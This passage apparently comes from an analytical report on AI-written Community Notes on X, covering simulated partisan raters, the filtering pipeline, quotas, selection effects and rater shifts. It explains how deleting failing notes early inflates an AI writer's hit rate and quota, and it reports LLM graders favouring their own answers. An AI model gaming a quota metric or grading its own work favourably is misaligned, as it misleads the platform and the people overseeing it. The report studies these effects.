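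The right-wing label moved Llama's personas 2.19 points to the right on the economic axis, while the left-wing label moved them 0.16 points, also to the right. Zephyr's personas moved 1.60 points to the right with the right-wing label and 1.99 points to the left with the left-wing one. Bernardelle and colleagues had no human answers to compare these shifts with. A model that starts on the left has further to move to reach a real conservative's position, so a bigger move to the right doesn't mean it simulates conservatives better or worse.

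### What might cause a gap

One possible cause is that models' training text includes less writing by conservatives, or more writing about them by their opponents. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Democrats misjudged Republicans' environmental attitudes by 1.49 standard deviations, while Republicans misjudged Democrats' by only 0.24. A model trained on what Democrats write about Republicans could make the same mistake. But the study's Republican bot was much more accurate than the Democrats were, so it did not simply reproduce their error.

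Another possible cause is post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into an assistant, often a cautious one. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three models before and after this stage. Before post-training, the models were mostly within about a point of voters who identified with neither party. Afterwards, all three were 1.0 to 3.4 points further left, close to strong Democrats, and their answers were about as ideologically consistent as those of strong partisans, more so than before.

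This suggests that post-training causes much of the lean, although one model, Llama 3.1 70B, was already clearly on the Democratic side in the 2022 survey before post-training. Models may also have started near the centre because they answered "support" to almost everything, including both liberal and conservative proposals. The researchers swapped the order of the answer options, but that wouldn't reveal this tendency.

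The same comparison could test accuracy if the models played Democrats and Republicans before and after post-training. The gap should already exist before post-training if training text causes it, and should appear or widen afterwards if post-training does.

The direction of the errors would also help distinguish between these explanations. A model's caution should make its simulated conservatives too moderate, whereas learning about conservatives from their opponents' descriptions should make them too extreme. If a model's own lean carries over into its conservative personas, their errors should be largest on the issues where the model's answers are furthest left.

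A gap in accuracy could also arise because one party's members differ more among themselves, which would make them harder for any method to predict individually. One way to check is to predict each Republican's answers from those of other Republicans with similar profiles, and do the same for Democrats. If these predictions show the same gap as the model's, variety within the party is the likely explanation.

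Noisier human data would also make even a perfect simulation look worse. In the South Korean study, a correlation calculated from 215 conservatives has a standard error of about 0.07, compared with 0.05 for the 365 liberals and 0.03 for the whole sample, and noise of that size lowers concordance. To see how much of the gap this explains, researchers could repeatedly draw 215 liberals at random and recalculate their score. They could also ask members of each party the same questions twice to see whether one party's answers are less reliable. Bang and colleagues found that people with weaker party attachments were no less consistent on a retest, but that finding doesn't show whether liberals and conservatives differ.

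Münker compared the models with group averages, so neither variety among raters nor sampling noise can easily explain his result. Even if an average came from only 100 conservatives whose ratings had a standard deviation of one point, sampling noise would add just 0.01 to the squared error, and the gap was 0.31. The gap more plausibly came from the models themselves or from conservative volunteers who were unlike other conservatives.

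### Calibrating to each party's published averages

An operator can correct part of a one-sided error without knowing its cause, by calibrating the simulated answers to each party's published totals.

Suppose 40% of real Republicans support a policy, but only 20% of simulated ones do. The "no" share must fall from 80% to 60%, so calibration takes a quarter of each persona's probability of answering "no" and adds it to the probability of answering "yes". A persona with a 10% chance of answering "yes" rises to 32.5%, and one with a 30% chance rises to 47.5%. The average is now 40%, and the personas are still in the same order.

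In Bang and colleagues' results, calibration by party removed the excess party gap by construction, but simulated answers on unrelated issues remained too strongly correlated, at 1.21 times the human level for Qwen and 2.03 times for Gemma. The adjustment treats each question separately, so it can't correct the correlations between a person's answers.

A comparison method used no language model and drew each answer at random from the published totals for the person's party. It matched those totals as well as any calibrated model did, and had a smaller correlation error than Gemma's calibrated demographic personas (1.97 against 2.64). Matching a party's averages is therefore not evidence that a simulation captures anything else about its members.

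A new note has no published party averages, and an operator with enough human ratings to calculate them would have little need to simulate ratings for that note. The operator could instead calibrate on old notes, so that simulated conservative raters have the same overall approval rate as real ones. In the next example, 60% of liberal raters approve of each of two notes.

| | Note X | Note Y | Average |
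|---|---|---|---|
| Real right-leaning raters | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Simulated right-leaning raters | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Simulated, after adding 10 points | 30% | 70% | 50% |

Calibration corrects the average of the simulated conservative ratings, but they still rank the two notes in the wrong order. With real ratings, the average of the liberal and conservative ratings is 65% for X and 45% for Y. With calibrated ratings, it is 45% for X and 65% for Y, so the system would wrongly choose Y.

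Calibration does fix uniform harshness, but that error affects a bridging algorithm least, because the algorithm already subtracts most of it as low rater leniency.

In the tweet ratings collected by Antelmi and colleagues, right-leaning personas endorsed tweets with and without persuasion techniques equally. The study had no human ratings for comparison, but if real conservatives endorse tweets with these techniques less, calibrating the personas' average rating would not correct the error. A system that used the personas to choose between drafts would then overestimate how much conservatives like the drafts that use persuasion techniques.

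## How AI filters screen notes before people rate them

The AI filters used on Community Notes in 2026 predict one outcome for each note, usually whether it will reach Helpful status, rather than simulating a left-leaning and a right-leaning rater. They hold back notes that will probably fail, and contributors rate the rest.

X applies some of these checks to every AI writer. The largest AI writer, which X's own team runs, adds several more.

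### Earning the right to submit notes

Developers connect their programs to Community Notes through the AI Note Writer API. A program can use it to fetch posts that may need a note, get a score for a draft, submit or delete a note, and follow the note's status and ratings.

According to Miller and colleagues, raters see a new program's notes only after its 50 most recent ones pass three checks. One check requires at least 95% of the notes to have working links, so no more than two can fail. Another requires at least 98% to pass a classifier that detects harassment and abuse, so no more than one can fail.

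The third check uses ClaimOpinion, a model that predicts whether raters will find a note helpful, based on whether it addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. X's team built it by fine-tuning DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, on the tags that raters attach to notes and on the notes' eventual statuses. At least 15 of a newcomer's 50 notes must score above the lowest fifth of notes that became Helpful, and no more than 15 may score below the lowest twentieth.

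This is a low bar, since 80% of Helpful notes score above the first mark by definition and a newcomer needs only 30% of its notes to do so. Of the 65 accounts that began the process, only five failed on ClaimOpinion, 13 never submitted 50 notes, and 15 passed every check but published nothing. The other 32 published notes, and 19 of those accounts are still active.

Writers can also request a ClaimOpinion score for any draft before submitting it. According to X's developer reference page *Evaluate Community Notes*, the reply contains a single score, with no separate scores for different viewpoints.

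### Quotas and feeds

After admission, the number of notes a program may submit each day depends on its hit rate, which is its Helpful notes minus its Not Helpful notes, divided by its total notes. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, 15% allows 200, and 20% or more allows 500. X uses the higher of the program's rates over its last 100 notes and over the last 14 days. The 14-day rate leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that choosing posts few people see doesn't count against writers.

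Other rules limit how many notes a writer can submit. Its daily submissions can't exceed five times its recent daily average, and its limit falls to two notes a day if eight of the last ten verdicts on its notes were Not Helpful.

Human writers have no such quota, and most would do badly under it. Among human notes with a verdict or at least ten ratings, 10.4% get a verdict of Helpful and 9.0% get Not Helpful. An AI writer with that record would have a hit rate of 1.4% (10.4% minus 9.0%) and could submit only the minimum of five notes a day.

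X also sorts candidate posts into four feeds by how strongly users have signalled that a post needs a note. The smallest feed averages 428 posts a day, each with several explicit requests for a note. The largest averages 24,389 and includes posts where a user only asked Grok, X's chatbot, whether the claim was true. To use the largest feed, a writer needs at least 100 more Helpful than Not Helpful notes in the past 90 days and a hit rate of at least 5%.

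### From a post to a submitted note

The X team's own program, the Community Writer, is subject to the same admission checks and quotas as other AI writers. Most of its screening happens before it submits anything.

It first chooses posts using the Notable Post Model, a small neural network that predicts whether a post will get a Helpful note from any writer. The inputs include the post's text, age and engagement, and its author's past record on Community Notes. The model also learns to drop posts with so few views that a note on them is unlikely to collect ten ratings.

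On the largest feed, the Notable Post Model keeps 17.1% of posts, which cuts the number to process by 83%. The full feed includes 73.4% of all posts on which a human-written note became Helpful, and the posts the model keeps include 55.8%. The model therefore discards about a quarter of the feed's posts that had a Helpful human-written note.

Two versions of Grok, one specially trained on Community Notes data, then research each remaining post. Each version either writes up to three drafts or declines to write a note. ClaimOpinion selects the best draft from each version, and the selected drafts go to three other models, called rejectors.

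The Helpfulness Rejector is another Grok model, trained on Community Notes data to predict whether a note on a given post will become Helpful. It can search the web and X. The Community Writer samples five predictions from it for each draft and lowers the passing threshold when more users have requested a note.

The Recent Context Rejector checks drafts for repeated mistakes. Its prompt contains the Community Writer's 100 most recent Helpful notes and 100 most recent failures, with an instruction to reject a draft only if it matches a specific pattern in those failures.

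The Screenshot Rejector checks the sources linked in draft notes on posts with pictures or video. If a draft claims that a photo is old, for example, the linked page must contain exactly the same photo. A draft that fails the first check must pass three more to get through this filter.

The Community Writer can return to a post after 45 minutes if it first tried soon after the post appeared. If a published note hasn't become Helpful, it also tries to improve the note after one hour and again after three hours. A fourth rejector blocks revisions that add too little to the original.

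The table shows how many posts reached each stage from 2 to 29 June 2026, excluding the later attempts and revisions. The number falls before the draft stage partly because the Community Writer skips posts it has already annotated.

| Feed | Posts | Kept by the post model | With a draft | With a submitted note | With a Helpful note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 11,995 | 11,995 | 6,938 | 1,969 | 206 |
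| Large | 64,627 | 55,840 | 41,922 | 12,496 | 988 |
| XL | 181,702 | 98,858 | 69,857 | 14,124 | 1,361 |
| XXL | 682,889 | 116,649 | 76,787 | 8,981 | 946 |

On the largest feed, the Community Writer drafted notes for 76,787 posts but submitted notes for only 8,981, so its filters held back every draft for 88% of the posts. On the smallest feed, they held back every draft for 72%. The Community Writer applies stricter thresholds where fewer users have asked for notes, which keeps its success rate similar across feeds. By the end of June, between 7.9% and 10.5% of posts with a submitted note had a Helpful note from the Community Writer, although some of the other notes may have lacked ratings.

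### Deleting notes after three ratings

The last filter uses real ratings. Once a submitted note has three, a deletion model predicts whether it will become Helpful, and the Community Writer withdraws the note if that seems unlikely. Withdrawing a note with three or four ratings requires a high-confidence prediction, while a lower confidence is enough for notes with five or more.

X supplies counts of tags and of helpful, somewhat helpful and not helpful ratings in three bands, for raters with negative, neutral and positive factors. The deletion model is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. Its inputs include combinations of the counts, so the model can treat approval from both sides differently from the same amount of approval from one side. For instance, multiplying the numbers of helpful ratings in the two outer bands gives four if each band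 has two and zero if one band has all four.

Only this filter in the process receives separate information about the two sides, and that information comes from people. Miller and colleagues do not report how much the three bands improve the filter's predictions over simple totals.

A note's first three ratings can be misleading. If 70% of raters would approve of the note and the first three are a random sample, the chance that all three reject it is 0.3³, or 2.7%. The chance is higher if the first raters come mainly from the side that likes the note less, and the bands help only if the model has learned to account for that imbalance.

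The quota gives AI writers a strong reason to delete weak notes early. Suppose a writer submits 100 notes, of which 20 become Helpful and 10 Not Helpful. Its hit rate is 10%, which allows 50 notes a day. If it deletes those 10 Not Helpful notes before they receive that status, they still count in the total but are no longer subtracted from the Helpful notes. The hit rate becomes 20%, and the daily limit rises to 500.

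Deleting a note keeps later raters from seeing it, but earlier raters already have. Columbia Journalism Review reported that an inaccurate AI-written note connected with the "No Kings" protests spread as a screenshot before contributors had finished rating it. The account that wrote it, Zesty Walnut Grackle, published 1,143 notes between 1 September and mid-November 2025, more than any other contributor (Mantzarlis, 2025, *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*).

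### What X's team reports, and what outsiders have counted

In June 2026, the Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that became Helpful, while using 22% of contributors' ratings. These shares imply that other writers needed almost four times as many ratings for each Helpful note.

X's Community Notes team wrote the report containing these figures and was evaluating a program it had built. The comparisons also don't control for which posts each writer chose. Early deletion explains part of the reduction in ratings, because a deleted note stops collecting them. Among notes that had received a verdict, collected enough ratings, or been deleted, the Community Writer had a higher success rate than other AI writers, but the difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.037).

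In an independent count, the R Street Institute found that 24 AI accounts wrote 7.4% of notes and 13.9% of Helpful notes from September 2025 to March 2026. Their monthly share of all notes grew from 0.2% to 12.7% over that period. In another, the online publication Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of the notes visible on X in the first three weeks of May. Indicator's count makes X's figure of 52% for June plausible, although the counts cover different periods and different sets of accounts.

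R Street's counts of ratings per Helpful note also agree in direction with X's figures, though the ratio between human and AI writers is three instead of nearly four. Among notes that received a verdict, R Street found that 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes were Helpful. This comparison is less reliable because it favors any writer that deletes failing notes before they receive a verdict.

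These counts don't measure how well the filters work. X's public data contain the notes that writers submitted but not the drafts that the filters rejected, so outsiders can't tell how many good notes the rejectors blocked. X's team has released the rejectors' prompts and the training code for the post and deletion models, so others can examine how the process works.

### Collaborative notes

In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, another form of AI writing in which a language model writes the first version and contributors suggest changes as they rate it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied all 19,146 versions of these notes up to 5 May.

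When someone with a strong record of writing Helpful notes flags a post, the model reads the post, its replies, any pictures or video and any existing notes, then writes a draft. Filters reject drafts that aren't in English, contain spam, are written in an unusual style or are scored low for accuracy by a language model. After a rejection, the system tries up to ten more times.

These gates check a draft's form and accuracy, whereas the Helpfulness Rejector predicts how raters will respond to it. Contributors then rate each version, which, like any other note, needs at least five ratings before the algorithm can score it. The model replaces a Not Helpful version fairly easily, but changes a Helpful one only for a strong reason, such as an inaccuracy. It also avoids minor rewrites. A note's status becomes final after two weeks without changes.

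Versions generally became more helpful as people contributed, especially when a suggestion challenged the draft's main claim. The model often adopted factual corrections and added context but rarely accepted subjective judgments about policy. The analysis of which suggestions helped most covers only 285 revisions, because each revision needed a note intercept for both versions and at least one adopted suggestion.

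Even so, collaborative notes became Helpful less often than notes written by people or AI alone. De and colleagues cite a shortage of ratings as a major reason. Each revision enters the system as a new note, and the 211,850 ratings and suggestions average about 11 per version. Most collaborative notes were on posts that had no other kind of note, so their success rate may also be low because those posts interest fewer raters.

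### Independent bots

No independent note-writing bot is publicly known to screen its drafts with simulated partisan raters. Operators don't have to publish their methods, so one of the active accounts may do this privately. The bots that operators have described mostly check evidence and sources.

One early bot, which nathanpmyoung described in *World's First AI Community Note*, used Claude Sonnet 4 to check that the linked page supported the note. The model then checked that the original post wasn't sarcastic or rhetorical, that the note described something that did happen rather than something that didn't, and that the correction was significant.

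In *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, Mahadevan describes a bot that writes notes only about US politics. One model discards posts on other subjects, and the bot then searches for fact-checks and primary sources. It uses only links returned by its search and drops any draft containing a link the writing model added. The remaining drafts must also pass ClaimOpinion. Mahadevan expects the bot to get a low helpfulness rating because of its subject, and under X's quota a low rating would also limit it to few notes a day.

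Two MIT researchers built the bot in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* and ran it for three months from November 2025. They prompted it to search for sources from across the political spectrum. The bot skipped 29.0% of posts because readers probably wouldn't find them misleading, and another 6.9% for lack of evidence. It then checked each draft's links, length and ClaimOpinion score.

The MIT bot still wrote many notes that raters thought unnecessary. On posts with both AI and human notes, raters who were not fully satisfied tagged the bot's notes "not needed" 36.6% of the time, compared with 25.7% for human notes. The bot often took jokes or personal opinions literally. R Street also found that raters criticized AI notes most often for being unnecessary. A simulated partisan could miss this problem too if it were prompted to judge only whether the note was accurate and fair.

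### One predicted outcome or two predicted camps

The bridging algorithm assigns helpful status, so a model trained to predict that status, unlike one trained on total approval, learns indirectly what raters on both sides accept. If notes that mock politicians fail because one camp rejects them, the model can learn to give mocking notes low scores without representing the camps.

An operator who predicts a note's outcome directly, instead of simulating raters, doesn't have to invent personas, place them on the axis of disagreement or correct a model that exaggerates one party's views. The training data also reflect the live system's additional rules, which a simulation would have to reproduce separately.

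The main drawback of a single prediction is that it doesn't show why a note is likely to fail. Suppose 90% of the left and 30% of the right would approve of one draft, while 60% of each camp would approve of another. Both drafts average 60% across the two camps, so a filter could reasonably give them the same score. Separate predictions for each camp would show that the first draft needs changes that appeal to the right, while the second needs to be more useful to everyone.

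A low score may also be unrelated to raters' opinions, because a model trained to separate Helpful notes from all others would learn to treat notes with too few ratings as failures. Miller and colleagues do not explain how they handled such notes when training the Helpfulness Rejector. A simulated jury avoids this problem because it predicts how people would rate the note if they saw it.

In the MIT field study, a good overall result coincided with a wider gap between the two sides. The table gives the average share of helpful ratings per note from raters in each group.

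| Raters | AI notes | Human notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 79.6% | 68.1% | 11.5 points |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 12.8 points |
| Right | 73.1% | 67.5% | 5.7 points |

All three groups rated the AI notes higher than the human ones, which is what a bridging system is meant to reward. But the difference was twice as large on the left as on the right, and the gap between left and right was 6.4 points for AI notes, compared with 0.6 for human notes. Differences between the posts may explain some of this, since people had written notes on only about half of the posts the bot covered. If a filter gave each note a single score, that score would reflect the higher ratings but wouldn't show the gap between left and right.

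Simulating raters from two camps could reveal such a gap before anyone rated the notes, but only if the predicted ratings were accurate to within a few points. No model prompted to rate as a partisan has shown that accuracy on Community Notes. The rater-history model in Supernotes (De et al., 2024) is more promising because it learned from real ratings of notes, but nobody appears to have compared it, on the same drafts, with a model that predicts Helpful status directly.

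An operator could also combine the methods by predicting each camp's ratings and giving them to a second model trained on final statuses. The deletion model already does something similar with real ratings. The second model could learn to correct a consistent error in one simulated camp, and the operator could still see which camp was likely to object.

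## How screening changes the human ratings that follow

A filter that decides which notes people see also affects the ratings they give. Notes that pass tend to get lower ratings than the filter predicted, and notes it rejects get none. Developers then train new filters on these incomplete ratings, and the Community Notes algorithm uses them to infer raters' positions.

### Why winning drafts score lower than predicted

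The draft with the highest predicted score is probably better than average, but the predictor has probably also overrated it, and human ratings won't include that error.

Suppose that 100 drafts for one post have true scores averaging 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that the predictor's errors have the same standard deviation. If scores and errors are normally distributed and unrelated, the highest prediction will be about 0.38 on average. Half of that draft's lead over the average comes from error, so its true score will be about 0.29. Choosing it is still better than choosing a draft at random, which would average 0.20. But an operator who believed the prediction would expect the note to come close to the 0.40 needed for Helpful status.

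De and colleagues' experiments with Supernotes show both the benefit and the shortfall. In the first experiment, 42 participants gave 1,008 ratings to notes on 100 posts, each with its best existing note and a Supernote. Participants preferred the Supernote 75.2% of the time.

That figure could reflect a preference for notes that merge several others rather than a benefit from screening. A follow-up experiment isolated the effect of screening by comparing Supernotes with random unscreened drafts. Participants preferred the Supernote 61.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if screening made no difference.

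As odds, the two preferences are about 3.0 to 1 and 1.6 to 1. Under standard models of paired comparison, such odds multiply, so a random draft would beat the best existing note by about 1.9 to 1, or 65% of the time. By this rough estimate, the AI writing contributed somewhat more than the screening did.

The predicted scores were still too high. Supernotes needed a predicted score above 0.40 to enter the first experiment, but their average score from participants' ratings was 0.32, against 0.24 for the existing notes. Picking the highest-scoring of 100 drafts would produce a shortfall like this, though probably a smaller one than the model's average error of 0.09 on ordinary notes might suggest. All the drafts for a post draw on the same notes, so the model's errors on them are probably similar, and an error shared by every draft doesn't affect which one is picked. However, it can raise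 the picked draft's score above the 0.40 cutoff, so the experiment would have favoured posts whose drafts the model overrated.

Another possible cause is the penalty that pulls scores toward zero when ratings are few. With about five ratings per note, a penalty constant of only 1.25 would reduce a true score of 0.40 to 0.32, even if chance played no part. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* gives a rough idea of the likely size of this effect. When it recalculated scores from about eight ratings per note, the average fell from 0.25 to 0.21 for AI notes and from 0.24 to 0.18 for human ones, though the recalculation also covered fewer notes.

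Using paid participants could have raised or lowered the scores. Paid participants may have been harsher than Community Notes volunteers, but people in experiments sometimes give the answers they think the researchers want, which would have raised the Supernotes' scores.

Comparing the existing notes' scores on X with their scores in the experiment would help to separate these explanations. If they had averaged 0.30 on X, for example, the experiment would have lowered them by a fifth. The same reduction would bring Supernotes predicted at 0.45 down to 0.36, leaving 0.04 of the shortfall for selection to explain. Without that comparison, the small number of ratings could plausibly account for most of the shortfall, and selection could add to it. Neither explanation accounts for the Supernotes' lead over the existing notes, because the existing notes had equally few ratings from the same people.

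### Rejected notes leave no ratings

A stricter filter can appear better than it is because the good notes it holds back never show up in the data. A larger share of the notes it passes succeed, even if it also rejects more good ones.

In June 2026, X's Community Writer held back every draft for 67,806 posts from its largest feed. If 2% of those posts would have earned a Helpful note (an illustrative figure), the filters prevented about 1,356 Helpful notes, compared with the 946 posts on which the program succeeded.

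Nobody has measured the true percentage. Two percent is low compared with the 10.5% success rate on posts where the program submitted a note. Anything above 1.4% would make the losses larger than the successes. But 67,806 is an upper limit on the number of posts the filters blocked permanently, because the program could try again later or when a post reached a smaller feed.

Even if the 2% were right, submitting every note might not be better. Giving each of the 67,806 notes the ten ratings it needs to become Helpful would take about 678,000 ratings, or 500 for each additional Helpful note. The R Street Institute counted 304 ratings per Helpful note for AI writers. The program would also have succeeded on only 3% of the posts it drafted notes for. If that rate held across all its notes, it would fall below the 5% hit rate that X requires for access to the feed.

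Volunteers also benefit when fewer of their ratings go to notes that don't become Helpful. Miller and colleagues report that 29% of ratings on the Community Writer's notes went to notes that became Helpful, compared with 17% for top human writers. They suggest this could keep volunteers engaged but did not test it. Publication seems to encourage writers too, according to Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI*. The share of notes rated Helpful peaked at 13.1% in March 2024 and later fell as low as 8.2%, so fewer writers got that encouragement.

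People can write notes on posts that the program skips, which reveals some of the filters' mistakes. In the largest feed, the model that chooses posts discarded about 24% of those that had a Helpful human-written note. It discarded 8% of such posts in the next largest feed and 2% in the third largest. Among all posts with a Helpful note, 30% had no AI-written note, so human writers cover many of the gaps.

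The filters that judge drafts have no comparable check. If a person later writes a Helpful note on the same post, that shows the post needed a note, but the rejected draft could still have been poor. A direct check would require people to rate a random sample of rejected drafts.

### Training on the notes that passed

The missing ratings also affect the next predictor, which has to learn from notes that an earlier one let through. Suppose that 12% of neutral notes succeed, but only 2% of sarcastic ones. The first predictor learns this and rejects all sarcastic notes except those with unusually strong sources, 12% of which succeed. In the new ratings, sarcastic and neutral notes therefore succeed equally often. A second predictor trained only on those ratings would learn that sarcasm doesn't affect a note's success, and would start passing badly sourced sarcastic notes.

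If the filter wrongly accepted a type of note, people's ratings of those notes would correct the mistake. Wrongly rejecting a whole type of note can go uncorrected for much longer, because people no longer rate the notes that could show the filter was wrong. Raters' tastes may also change without the filter's operator noticing.

The Community Writer creates a loop of this kind when it checks drafts against its own recent failures, which include notes that its deletion model withdrew. If the deletion model wrongly withdraws a note, the filter can reject similar drafts because of it, and raters then cannot show that the deletion was a mistake. The filter's instructions limit this problem by requiring a specific match with past failures.

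The model that chooses posts is less exposed to this problem because it learns from Helpful notes by any writer. X also records the details of every post in the feeds, including those the program skips. But the Community Writer now produces about half of all Helpful notes, so a skipped post is less likely to get one. The model may learn to treat such posts as not needing notes.

A model trained to predict Helpful status also learns the scoring algorithm's errors, such as failing to publish helpful notes, as happened in Truong and colleagues' simulations. If the algorithm misses certain kinds of helpful notes more often, a filter trained on published statuses will learn to reject those kinds before anyone rates them.

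### How raters' positions could shift

Removing some notes can also change the scores of the notes that remain. The algorithm places raters on whichever axis best explains their disagreements, so that axis depends on which notes they have rated.

Suppose that 60 notes divide raters by party and 20 divide them just as strongly by trust in institutions. The algorithm's single axis will mostly follow party. If a filter removes 50 of the partisan notes, the trust notes outnumber the remaining partisan ones two to one, and the axis could switch to trust. The algorithm would then be much less able to subtract partisan approval from the scores of the ten partisan notes that remain. If four in five raters leaned left, a note that mainly the left liked could score well because of its overall popularity.

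When Andreou and Sirivianos refitted their model to a subset of topics, the main axis moved. They weren't studying AI filters, and a filter would probably move the axis less and more slowly, because the algorithm also uses ratings of human-written notes, which the filter doesn't screen.

Any change would still spread beyond the screened notes. According to X's documentation page *Open-source code*, X reruns both stages of scoring as often as possible on the latest data. When raters' positions change, the score of a note written entirely by a person can therefore change too.

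Screening may also change whose ratings count. According to X's *Contributor scores*, a rating counts toward a newcomer's minimum of ten only if the note has at least five ratings. If a program deletes a note after three ratings, those ratings presumably don't count toward the minimum.

Raters must also match the algorithm's early verdicts at least about two thirds of the time, and screening could make this easier for raters who approve notes indiscriminately. In the R Street Institute's data, someone who approved every note would match 68.5% of the verdicts on human notes, just enough to pass, but 88.8% of the verdicts on AI notes. This calculation ignores X's other rules and assumes that people are equally likely to rate any note that has a verdict.

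### When timing looks like quality

Published outcomes can mislead even for notes that people do rate, because notes differ in how many people see them. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* examined this using 1,614 notes from its own bot, 1,332 human-written notes on the same set of posts, and 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

The bot's notes had a raw Helpful rate of 13.1%, compared with 18.0% for human notes. But AI programs could annotate a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write at any time. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The median human note collected 51 ratings and the median AI note 22, which made it harder for the bot's notes to reach Helpful status.

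The study corrected for this by keeping only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, so that notes on the same post had the same raters and the same number of ratings. It then reran the Community Notes algorithm on those ratings. The table compares this method with simpler corrections.

| Notes included | AI notes Helpful | Human notes Helpful | Average AI score | Average human score |
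|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notes | 13.1% | 18.0% | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| At least 10 ratings | 18.7% | 20.9% | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| At least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| At least 50 ratings | 29.4% | 28.8% | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Written within 30 minutes of each other | 21.6% | 20.7% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Rated by the same people | 2.4% | 1.9% | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The bot's disadvantage disappears when its notes get similar exposure. The difference in scores among common raters was statistically significant, but the difference in Helpful status was not. Few notes in that comparison became Helpful because each had only about eight ratings.

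X doesn't record the order in which people read the notes, so the common-rater method can't correct for it. Someone who had already read a good human note might find a later AI note unnecessary, or might find it more convincing because of what the first note said. The bot's advantage was also small. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, the two ratings were equal 71% of the time, and the AI note was rated higher in 54.4% of the remaining comparisons.

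The choice of posts matters as much as timing. Across X, the R Street Institute found that 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes became Helpful, whereas human notes did better in the field study's raw results. The human notes in that study were on posts that users had already flagged, and they became Helpful about twice as often as human notes in general. Much of the AI writers' lead across the site may therefore come from writing on posts where people want a note.

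A predictor trained on raw statuses could learn these differences in exposure as if they were differences in quality. Waiting for more evidence that a post needs a note can also reduce exposure. In June 2026, the median post was about ten hours old in X's smallest feed, which requires the most requests from users, and about three hours old in the largest. The Community Writer mostly avoids this delay by using the large feed, and its surviving note came first on 60% of the posts that other writers also covered. Any difference between its success rate and the MIT bot's would therefore partly reflect speed.

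### Notes that lose their status

In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) found that 30.2% of the 43,782 notes they studied, which X had displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024, later lost their Helpful status and disappeared. This happened more often on posts about politics or health and on posts by accounts with many followers.

Some of these losses would happen even if raters didn't change their behaviour. A note appears as soon as its score passes the threshold, and a few unusually favourable early ratings can push it past. Its score will then tend to fall as more people rate it, as with drafts chosen for their high predicted scores.

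Chuai and colleagues found that displaying a note also changed how people rated it. Notes received 39% more ratings in the four hours after they first appeared than in the four hours before, and the increase was 89% for notes that later disappeared. Most of the additional ratings were favourable, but raters who usually disagreed with the note's writer became more negative, particularly toward notes that later disappeared.

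These dissimilar raters gave only 7.9% of the ratings in that period. When the researchers reran the algorithm without the ratings these raters gave after display, scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared. The researchers concluded that polarised or strategic rating explained the disappearances better than poor quality did.

The experiment shows that these ratings lowered the scores, not that the notes deserved to stay. A bridging system is supposed to require approval from people who usually disagree with the writer, so excluding those people would raise the score of a one-sided note too. But dissimilar raters also turned against notes that cited high-quality sources, which is harder to explain as a response to bad notes. The data can't distinguish honest disagreement from partisan bias or an organised campaign.

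The classification of raters is also uncertain. Chuai and colleagues estimated 200 factors for each rater and each note with no penalty on the factors' size, or about 4.5 estimated numbers per rating. Some of the measured similarity between raters could therefore be noise.

Organised rating campaigns do occur. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note that corrected a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and became Helpful after about three hours. The account that made the claim then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram followers to rate the note not helpful, and about a day later the note lost its Helpful status. The timing doesn't prove that the request caused the loss, but the investigation found at least twenty more such requests from this channel and one other.

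A simulated jury drawn at random from all contributors would not reflect this change in who rates a note. To predict whether a note will stay on the site, a model would also have to predict who will rate it after it appears.

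## When language models both write and grade consensus

A language model can write a text meant to satisfy both sides of a dispute and then predict whether both sides will approve of it. Grading is circular when the prediction comes from the model that wrote the text, from a related model, or from one trained on its output. The grader may then overlook the writer's mistakes because it makes the same ones.

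### Degrees of circular grading

Grading is most circular when the same model writes and grades the text, for example when GPT-4o drafts a note and then rates it in the roles of a Republican and a Democrat. No person has judged the draft, so the only information about human opinion in the rating is what the model learned in training.

A different model from the same developer is a slightly more independent grader than the model that wrote the text, but the two probably share much of their training data. Even models from different developers learn largely from the same public text.

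A grader trained on human ratings has information that the writer lacks, especially if people have rated that writer's own texts. The Supernotes rater model was trained on ratings of notes that contributors submitted before X allowed AI writers, so its training data included no ratings of drafts by GPT-4o-mini, the model whose work it graded.

In the mildest form, people make the final decision but see only texts that a model has approved. X's collaborative notes work this way. A language model scores each AI-written draft for accuracy before contributors can rate it.

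### Preference for a model's own style

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues had eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote which.

A model may rank its own answer highly because that answer really is the best. To allow for this, the researchers compared different judges' rankings of the same answer:

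self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

If a model ranks its own answer second and the other judges rank it fourth on average, the model's self-preference is 2. Self-preference averaged 1.22 positions, out of a possible seven. All eight models favoured their own answers, by between 0.32 positions for Qwen3.8-27B and 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

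Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges also ranked them highest, so its self-preference was only 0.97. Qwen3.8-27B ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of the competing ones, and the other judges ranked them slightly lower still.

Hiding the writers' names did not prevent the bias, and revealing them reduced it only from 1.24 to 1.15 on the same questions. Removing the scoring criteria also made little difference. The models were probably responding to style, formatting or habits of reasoning rather than to a name.

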